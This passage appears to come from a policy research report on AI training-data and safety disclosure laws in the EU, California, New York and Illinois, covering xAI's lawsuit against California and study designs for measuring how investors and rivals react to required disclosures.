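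Companies reported less about both strong and weak drugs. The simple model, in which the best companies always publish, can't explain this. Kao's evidence suggests that companies feared helping rivals. In competitive markets, for example, they delayed reporting results that a rival could have used to invalidate a later patent. An AI developer has a similar reason to hide a success if the details would help others copy it.

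Competition also made drug companies less likely to design trials that would produce information useful to rivals. A reporting law can't fix this, because the company has no such information to report. An AI developer could similarly choose not to run tests that would reveal useful information.

Kao describes all of this as voluntary disclosure, although US law required companies to report many trial results from 2007. The law had large exemptions, and in some cases it let companies delay reporting by up to two more years, such as while they sought approval for a new use of a drug. The 13 percent therefore measures what companies do when they have some freedom not to report. AI developers usually have to publish something, but they have a lot of freedom to keep it vague.

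### Europe's training-data summaries

The EU's duty to publish a summary of training content began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, far less detailed than the Commission's template requires.

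For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for completed summaries of training content. They found four labeled summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

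Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 points, such as whether the developer had named its contact person or described its public datasets. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can find and understand it:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
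| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft left out whole sections. It answered the form's question about whether it trained on public datasets by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the document to meet the legal duty, so its grade may be unfair.

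The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a rival could learn from it. Bria AI scored well partly because it used only licensed data, which the template asks little about. The early publishers also had the least to lose, since several of them release their models openly and a data summary gave away few of their remaining secrets. This pattern fits the theory of proprietary costs, but five documents are too few to confirm it, and the large companies may really have been waiting for legal clarity.

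Companies published more summaries as the first possible fines approached. By July 2026, Maynard's dataset of summaries covered eleven models from seven providers. These now included Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI last updated its GPT-5.5 summary on July 29, four days before enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Blankvoort and Pandit's group in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries by the deadline and listed 20 as missing. The group's later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, reached 80.

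Some of that growth reflects better searching, but the timing suggests that developers responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty itself. In late August, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

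Even published summaries can be hard to find. The Dublin group found those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, although the rules require a developer to provide the summary alongside the model. A copyright lawyer or a rival with a research team can do that search, but most investors will learn what the summaries contain only if someone reports it, perhaps weeks later.

The template also limits what even a careful reader can learn. Developers report the size of their data in one of three broad bands, so the largest developers are likely to tick the same box. This protects a real secret, because the size of a dataset gives a rough idea of the computing power behind a model, and the AI laws let developers keep that computing power private (Shen, Liu and colleagues, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026). In *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*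 (2025), Scannell, Moore and Keaveny of the law firm William Fry describe the result as transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail.

Companies have less room to be vague in short factual fields. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI had to identify any earlier model that GPT-5.5 depended on, and it answered that GPT-5.5 is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had trained a new base model, which the version number doesn't reveal.

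### California's high-level summaries

California's AB 2013 lists twelve topics that developers must cover when they disclose their training data, but it provides no form. Shen and colleagues trace how the bill weakened as it moved through the legislature. Opponents argued that revealing training data could hinder competition. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

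The three largest developers then interpreted "high-level" differently. OpenAI posted a short document that groups its data into broad sources, such as public, partner, user and synthetic data (generated by AI models). Google posted a similarly brief statement on all its generative AI services, from advertising and YouTube to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic, including some of its methods for acquiring and processing data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

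Google wrote that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which would be true of almost any large collection of text. Because one statement covers every service, Google could also change the data behind one model without revising the statement, so investors and rivals would not learn of the change from it.

A vague disclosure works much like no disclosure. If one summary is vague and the others are precise, readers may suspect that the company behind it is hiding something. If most summaries are vague, readers can't single out any company, and a developer gains little by being the first to give details. Anthropic's fuller statement could put some pressure on the others, but OpenAI and Google appear to have faced no penalty for their brief ones so far.

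A false summary would also be hard to catch. A model can learn from a book without ever repeating it, so failing to extract the text does not show that the developer left it out of the training data. Shen and colleagues think people with inside knowledge, such as data workers or suppliers, may have to prompt any check of a claim. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

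### Safety frameworks and launch reports

The way a developer tests a model can limit what its safety disclosure tells readers. Suppose two developers each have a model with a 10 percent chance of breaking into a certain kind of network on each independent attempt. A developer that allows one attempt would expect to report a success rate of 10 percent, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success would expect to report about 65 percent. Both figures would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think the second model was far more dangerous.

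Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the least visible part of a safety claim is the decisions each developer makes about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. No rule makes developers disclose these as decisions. Better access to a developer's documents would not by itself make its results comparable with another's.

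SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore at least know that something is missing. A developer that uses vaguer wording instead doesn't have to explain what it left out, which gives developers some reason to prefer vagueness to redaction.

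### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI tried to remove the duty altogether. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the AB 2013 deadline. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets, and how it uses them, are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public." It claimed that the law would take its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and force it to speak, in breach of the First. xAI also argued that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers, so the real beneficiaries would be competitors.

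In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown how its own data differed from its competitors', according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. He also thought the summaries required by the law were probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than other speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries help people choose between AI models.

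The decision covered only temporary relief, and xAI appealed. In a July brief, California argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. Atkins, in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026), reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The duty to publish remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings.

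OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to claim that compliance destroys secrets. But OpenAI, at least, could comply easily because it disclosed so little. xAI also posted a summary that lists broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. The state's argument that the law is harmless depends on summaries staying this general, but consumers learn little from summaries this general.

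xAI has a better case against what the state might demand later. The statute says that a summary must include the twelve topics but is not limited to them, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing where the state's power to demand information ends. A ruling that allowed only general descriptions would leave the present summaries as they are and make it harder for the state to require more.

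A broad win for xAI would also affect the safety laws. xAI wants the courts to narrow the *Zauderer* doctrine, which comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case and makes it fairly easy for governments to require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. Under xAI's reading, the doctrine would apply only to preventing deceptive advertising, or only to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that accepting this argument would cast doubt on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and could affect financial and environmental disclosures as well.

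### What each format lets others learn

Legislators can choose formats that make a disclosure harder to weaken or less useful to rivals. Few formats do both:

| Format | What investors can learn | What rivals can learn | How the company can still limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | General intentions and risks | Little beyond general methods | Vague wording, one text for many products |
| Fixed template | How companies compare | The same comparison, including gaps in their own data | Broad bands, evasive answers |
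| Independent audit | Whether the company kept its promises | Little about how the model works | Redactions, a framework that promises little |
| Delayed publication | The company's record over time | Details that are partly out of date | Waiting until the last permitted day |
| Aggregated figures | How common a problem is in the industry | The same | Staying anonymous |
| Confidential filing with a public summary | Whatever the company puts in the summary | The same | Choosing what to summarize |
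| Search tool for training data | Whether particular works are in the data | The list of sources, if they can run enough searches | Limits on searches, narrow matching rules |

Templates are the most direct answer to vague wording, but Europe's template still relies heavily on written descriptions. Blankvoort and colleagues found that developers filled it in very differently, and think a more structured form would have made the summaries much easier to compare. Martino Lena wants to apply the idea to safety claims through a public taxonomy, which would show developers' choices without dictating them. For example, if a developer had to state how many attempts it gave a model, readers could compare the 10 and 65 percent results fairly. Rivals would learn something about the developer's testing but nothing about how to build the model.

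Audits offer investors the most information while revealing the least to rivals. Under the Illinois law, an auditor must describe any material deviation from the company's framework, so a single sentence from the auditor could change what investors expect without revealing any technical detail. But the company hires the auditor and writes the framework, so a developer that promised only to "consider" outside testing would pass easily.

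Delayed publication suits patents better than it would suit AI models. If a technical detail lost half its value to rivals every three months (a rate invented for illustration), publishing it six months late would cut the proprietary cost by three-quarters. But by then the developer would probably have replaced the model, so investors could use the information mainly to judge whether the developer had told the truth at launch.

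Aggregated reports may not hide which company had an incident. Suppose that a state report reveals one serious incident among five developers, and that investors would value the responsible company at $10 billion less if they knew its name. With no other clues, they might value each company at $2 billion less. The other four could recover their losses by announcing that the incident was not theirs, and the fifth company's silence would then identify it. In practice, companies often refuse to comment on incidents, because a company that denies one would look guilty if it did not deny the next.

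Filing confidentially with a regulator almost entirely prevents rivals from using a company's disclosure against it, but also leaves investors with nothing to react to. A public summary restores some of the information, but the company usually writes that summary. The regulator has both versions, and developers would have more reason to write accurate summaries if it routinely compared them.

Shen and colleagues describe another form of disclosure, not required by AB 2013, in which a developer lets people ask whether a particular document is in its training data and answers yes or no. An author would learn far more from this than from any summary, and investors could use the answers to estimate how many copyright claims the developer might face. A rival could submit thousands of queries and reconstruct much of the source list, so the developer would need to limit each person's queries. It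 would also have to decide what counts as a match. If only identical wording counted, a developer could train on a paraphrase of a book and truthfully answer no when asked about the book.

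## Studies that could measure the effect of required AI disclosure

No published event study seems to have measured how investors react to disclosures that AI laws require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws will affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves. The nearest study, *How to Disclose?* (2026), compares projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter before and after the company introduced its own AI disclosure policy in August 2023.

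Researchers could study the AI laws by measuring price changes when reports come out, comparing developers that the laws treat differently, tracking what rivals do after a report, or persuading a regulator to run a trial.

### Dates a study could use

| Date | What becomes public | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any model launch | Transparency report | The product comes out the same day |
| Early 2027, then every quarter | Anthropic's financial results as a listed company | Securities law requires them, not the AI laws |
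| January 1, 2027 | New York frameworks, California's first incident report | Markets are closed until January 4 |
| August 2, 2027 | European training summaries for models released before August 2025 | Developers can publish early |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois frameworks, New York's first incident report | Markets are closed until January 3 |
| From 2028 | Summaries of Illinois audits | Each developer has its own date |

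The January dates are of limited use for these studies because several releases are due at the same time. The state agencies also send their incident reports to the governor and legislators, so the public may not see them until later.

The EU AI Act's deadline for older models, August 2, 2027, is a Monday, when markets are open. The deadline is still in force after the July 2026 amendments, according to *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. By the deadline, Anthropic's shares will have about 170 trading days of prices, enough to fit a market model to 120 days.

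The Illinois audits will be the most informative reports, but their publication dates aren't known yet because each depends on when the auditor finishes and how long the developer then waits to publish.

Researchers should also avoid days when Anthropic's share price may move for other reasons, such as when limits on selling shares end. Most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the offering, and the co-founders and other large holders for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These limits should end around mid-May and mid-November 2027.

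Disclosure requirements could change during a study. On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### An event study of dated reports

One study could test whether a developer's share price rises when its report is better than expected and falls when the report is worse. The study would need share prices, the exact time each report came out, and a record of what people expected.

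Analysts don't forecast safety findings, so the researcher would have to collect forecasts. The researcher could open a prediction market, whose price gives the probability of an outcome, or pay a panel of analysts to estimate that probability. Both methods need a clear yes-or-no question, such as "Will the auditor find that the company has substantially complied?" The surprise is then the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus the forecast probability. If forecasters put the chance of compliance at 90 percent, a pass is a surprise of +0.1 and a fail is a surprise of −0.9.

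The auditor, the developer and state officials may know the result before the public does, and some of them might bet on it or tell others. The researcher should record the probability before the auditor finishes and again on the day before publication. A large change between the two would suggest a leak.

Audits suit this method better than launch reports because a bad result should fairly clearly lower the price. According to the law firm Cooley's guide *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, so a bad audit could cost a developer much more than the state fine.

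The harder problem is the small number of reports. Suppose four listed developers (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, for example) publish on the same four days each year, and each share has a residual volatility of 3 percent a day. If the sixteen abnormal returns were independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.75 percent (3 percent divided by the square root of 16). Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.1 percent.

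But news that moves one AI company tends to move the others. If the correlation between any two companies is 0.5, the calculation becomes:

standard error = 3% × √[(1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 16] = 1.19%

The minimum detectable effect rises to 3.3 percent, and the sixteen reports provide only as much information as about six independent ones. Adding OpenAI after it goes public would lower the minimum only to 3.25 percent, while doubling the number of dates would lower it to 2.3 percent.

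Annual reports give a researcher even less to work with:

| Publication schedule | Minimum detectable effect after one year | After five years | Years needed to detect a 1% effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen independent reports a year | 2.1% | 0.9% | 4 to 5 |
| Four developers on the same four days a year | 3.3% | 1.5% | 11 |
| Four developers once a year, on different days | 4.2% | 1.9% | 18 |
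| Four developers once a year, on the same day | 6.6% | 3.0% | 44 |

For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price, 6.6 percent is about $100 billion. A study of one year's annual safety reports could detect an average effect of that size but would probably miss one of $10 billion. If share prices show no statistically significant reaction to the first Illinois audits, that will be almost no evidence that investors ignore the audits.

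Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that volatility on publication days is the same as the normal volatility measured on other days. If a researcher estimated volatility from only the four publication days, the effect would have to be about 5 percent for the study to detect it.

If researchers know the minute of publication and volatility is even through the day, they can lower the 3.3 percent to 1.3 percent by using a one-hour window. This window would suit an auditor's one-sentence conclusion better than it would a long framework.

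Researchers can also compare four developers that publish on the same day, so that news affecting all four cancels out. If surprises vary independently between companies, researchers could use sixteen reports to detect a price difference of about 1.7 percent for a typical difference in surprise (one standard deviation). This comparison can't detect contagion, because any effect that the four companies share also cancels out.

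If price changes consistently matched the surprises, that would be evidence that investors use the reports. A result would count against an effect only if it were precise, for example if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded changes larger than 1 percent.

### Developers on either side of a legal threshold

If a law requires only developers above a threshold to publish a framework, researchers can compare developers just above it with similar ones just below it. Later differences between the two groups may be due to the requirement. The data would be each developer's revenue, estimated computing power, releases, published safety tests and, where it exists, share price. If the requirement matters, the groups should start to differ when the law takes effect, and not before. If they keep changing in the same way, and there are enough companies to detect a difference, the requirement probably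 has little effect.

Very few companies are near the $500 million revenue threshold. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a small AI business inside a large company counts as large. The useful comparisons are independent developers such as Moonshot, which was too small for the fuller duties when it released Kimi K3.

A permutation test comparing developers above the disclosure threshold with an equal number below it needs at least eight developers to reach the usual 5 percent significance level, however large the effect. Six developers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if all three covered developers changed more than all three others, the two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 10 percent. Eight developers can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 3 percent.

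The computing threshold is even harder to use. Developers can keep private how much computing power they use, so a researcher can't be sure who is just below 10²⁶ operations. A developer could also deliberately stay below the threshold to avoid the duties, and would then differ from the others in how much it values secrecy.

A before-and-after comparison avoids the threshold but has a similar problem. Researchers often compare states that adopt a law at different times, but people everywhere can read the reports that California requires developers to post online. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. If so, researchers have no unaffected US developers to use for comparison, and anything else that changed in 2026, such as Anthropic's listing, could explain any difference they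 find.

Researchers could still study developers that grow past the revenue threshold. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a growing developer takes on the fuller duties on a known date. In Illinois, from 2028, it must arrange an audit within 90 days of first qualifying, if it has not already done so. Researchers could compare each developer before and after it qualifies, and pool several cases over the years.

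Weak compliance would also make an effect harder to detect. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally refuse to publish its training data if a truthful account would expose it to larger penalties under copyright or privacy law. If only 60 percent of covered developers comply, and the duty affects only those that do, the average effect across all covered developers is 60 percent of the effect on those that comply. A study would then need nearly three times as many companies as it would under full compliance.

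Researchers could get larger samples by studying broader rules. California's training-data law, AB 2013, also covers companies that fine-tune or otherwise substantially modify generative AI systems, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. Securities filings cover even more companies. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed the AI risks that US listed companies describe in their annual reports and produced a dataset of them. Researchers could use such data to find when each company first warned of a particular risk. But most of these companies use AI and do not train frontier models, so the results might not apply to the few that do. Annual reports also tend to come out close to the year's financial results, and investors' reaction to those results could hide a small reaction to one paragraph about AI.

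### Tracking what rivals do next

To learn what rivals really do, researchers would have to follow their work for months after each report, as Krieger did with drug companies.

The simplest measure is the time a rival takes to match a capability. Researchers need a rule for what counts as a match, such as counting the first rival model that scores within two points of the discloser's model on the same independent test. By a rough version of that rule, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 preview after 130 days.

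The time rivals take to match a new model can't by itself show the effect of a report, because rivals also learn from the product. A better comparison uses facts that only the report reveals. Anyone with an account can see that a new model is good at mathematics, but outsiders usually can't see how the developer tested it for cyber capability or why it replaced a safeguard. If rivals adopt the testing methods described in reports sooner than similar methods that developers at first kept private, the reports probably helped them. Rivals' own later reports would often show which methods they had adopted.

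Changes to safety policies may provide the most direct evidence. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a large developer that materially changes its framework must also publish a justification. A researcher could check whether each justification cites a rival's model or report. If a developer named a competitor's weak safeguards as its reason for relaxing its own, that would show that the competitor influenced the change. A justification that mentions no rival would not rule out such influence, because the company writes the text and could leave that out.

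Research hiring and computing orders are less useful. Job advertisements have dates and often name a field, so a rise in hiring for cyber testing after a rival's report would suggest a response to it. Listed developers publish their total commitments to buy computing, but private ones don't. Computing contracts also take so long to negotiate that a researcher could rarely connect one to a single report.

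Release dates are easy to collect, but a study of them would take years. If launch reports raised the chance of a rival's release in the following week from the 26 percent typical of 2025 to 50 percent, a study would need about 30 launches to detect the increase. Detecting an increase to 36 percent would take about 160 launches, or ten years of releases at the 2025 rate.

There would be evidence of an effect if rivals responded sooner to facts that only the reports revealed, and more often after the laws took effect than before. If rivals adopted disclosed and undisclosed methods equally fast, the reports would probably not be helping them much. The main weakness of this comparison is that developers often work on the same idea at the same time, as DeepSeek may have been doing before it saw o1, so work a rival had already begun would look like a quick response to a report.

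### A regulator's own trial

A regulator could remove much of this uncertainty by deciding when reports come out. It could set a fixed hour for publication, as statistics agencies do, so that researchers could measure market reactions over short windows. It could also randomize the order in which developers publish, so that the date would not depend on a developer's plans or the state of the market.

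Illinois audits are the best candidates for a study that randomizes publication dates, because the law already allows 30 days between receipt and publication. If developers agreed, the state could pick each publication day at random from that period. Launch reports are poorly suited to this because developers must publish them at or before launch.

New York's regulator can consider new publication rules, though it is unclear whether they could include random publication dates. The state might find a research partner in a new center at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the center has $55 million in donations and capital, and will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks.

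Suppose the regulator holds four rounds a year. In each, it picks two of the four listed developers at random to publish on one day, and the other two publish two weeks later. On each of the eight publication days, a researcher compares the two companies that publish with the two that don't. With the same volatility and correlation as before, the minimum detectable effect is 2.1 percent for a full day and about 0.8 percent for a one-hour window. Both are smaller than the 3.3 percent for four shared dates, but this design measures only the difference between disclosers and rivals, which would be zero if every report affected the whole industry equally.

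The regulator could also ask rivals, in confidence, how they responded to each report. Under current guidance, large developers must send New York a summary of their internal-use risk assessments within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state could add questions to that filing, such as whether anyone at the company had read a rival's report and whether the company then changed a test, a safeguard or a release date.

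Companies might not answer honestly. A developer that wants lawmakers to repeal the disclosure requirement has reason to exaggerate how much rivals' reports help it, and one that copied a method has reason to deny it. The regulator could check for this by asking about several reports, including one whose randomly assigned publication date had not yet arrived. If as many companies claimed to have learned from the unpublished report as from the published ones, their answers would not be reliable evidence of what they learned.

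Answers would also have to stay secret, and New York's public-records exemption for internal-use assessments might not cover them. If several states took part, they could share answers through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using the platform for safety reports.

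A trial that published reports on randomly chosen days would show an effect if prices moved on those days and not on others, or if rivals reported changes only after a report was public. Small, precise estimates of the price change, and identical answers from rivals about published and unpublished reports, would be evidence against an effect.

The most important reports would be the hardest to include in a trial that randomly assigns publication dates. Delaying a serious warning could put people in danger, and securities law might force a publicly traded developer to tell shareholders about a serious finding before the assigned date. If the regulator had to exempt such cases, the trial would mostly cover routine reports and would understate how much investors care about reports of serious problems.

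### Registering the analysis in advance

Researchers can register a study by filing a dated plan before the results exist. Registration is very important for studies of share prices, because anyone can download the data the day after an announcement and try many calculations.

A researcher might try three windows and three benchmarks, then report the strongest of the nine results. If the results were independent, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one looked significant at the 5 percent level even if the developer's report had no effect. The results overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Existing AI studies leave much room for such choices, including which date Gong treats as the main one and the disputed question of whether xAI is a frontier developer.

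A registered plan for studying the August 2027 summaries would name the companies, the rule for deciding when each one published, the event window, the benchmark and the expected direction of the price change. It would also give the minimum detectable effect, so readers would know beforehand whether a null result could be informative. Registration can't make up for a small sample, but it makes a null result harder to hide because the plan stays on record even if no journal publishes the study.

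If researchers publish their plan early, a developer that knows the study window could release good news during it. Some registries let researchers keep a plan private until the study is finished, which solves that problem but makes it hard to know whether anyone has already registered a study of AI disclosures. The forecasts also need a fixed date, and because developers can publish their summaries early, researchers would have to write the questions and collect the first probabilities well before August.
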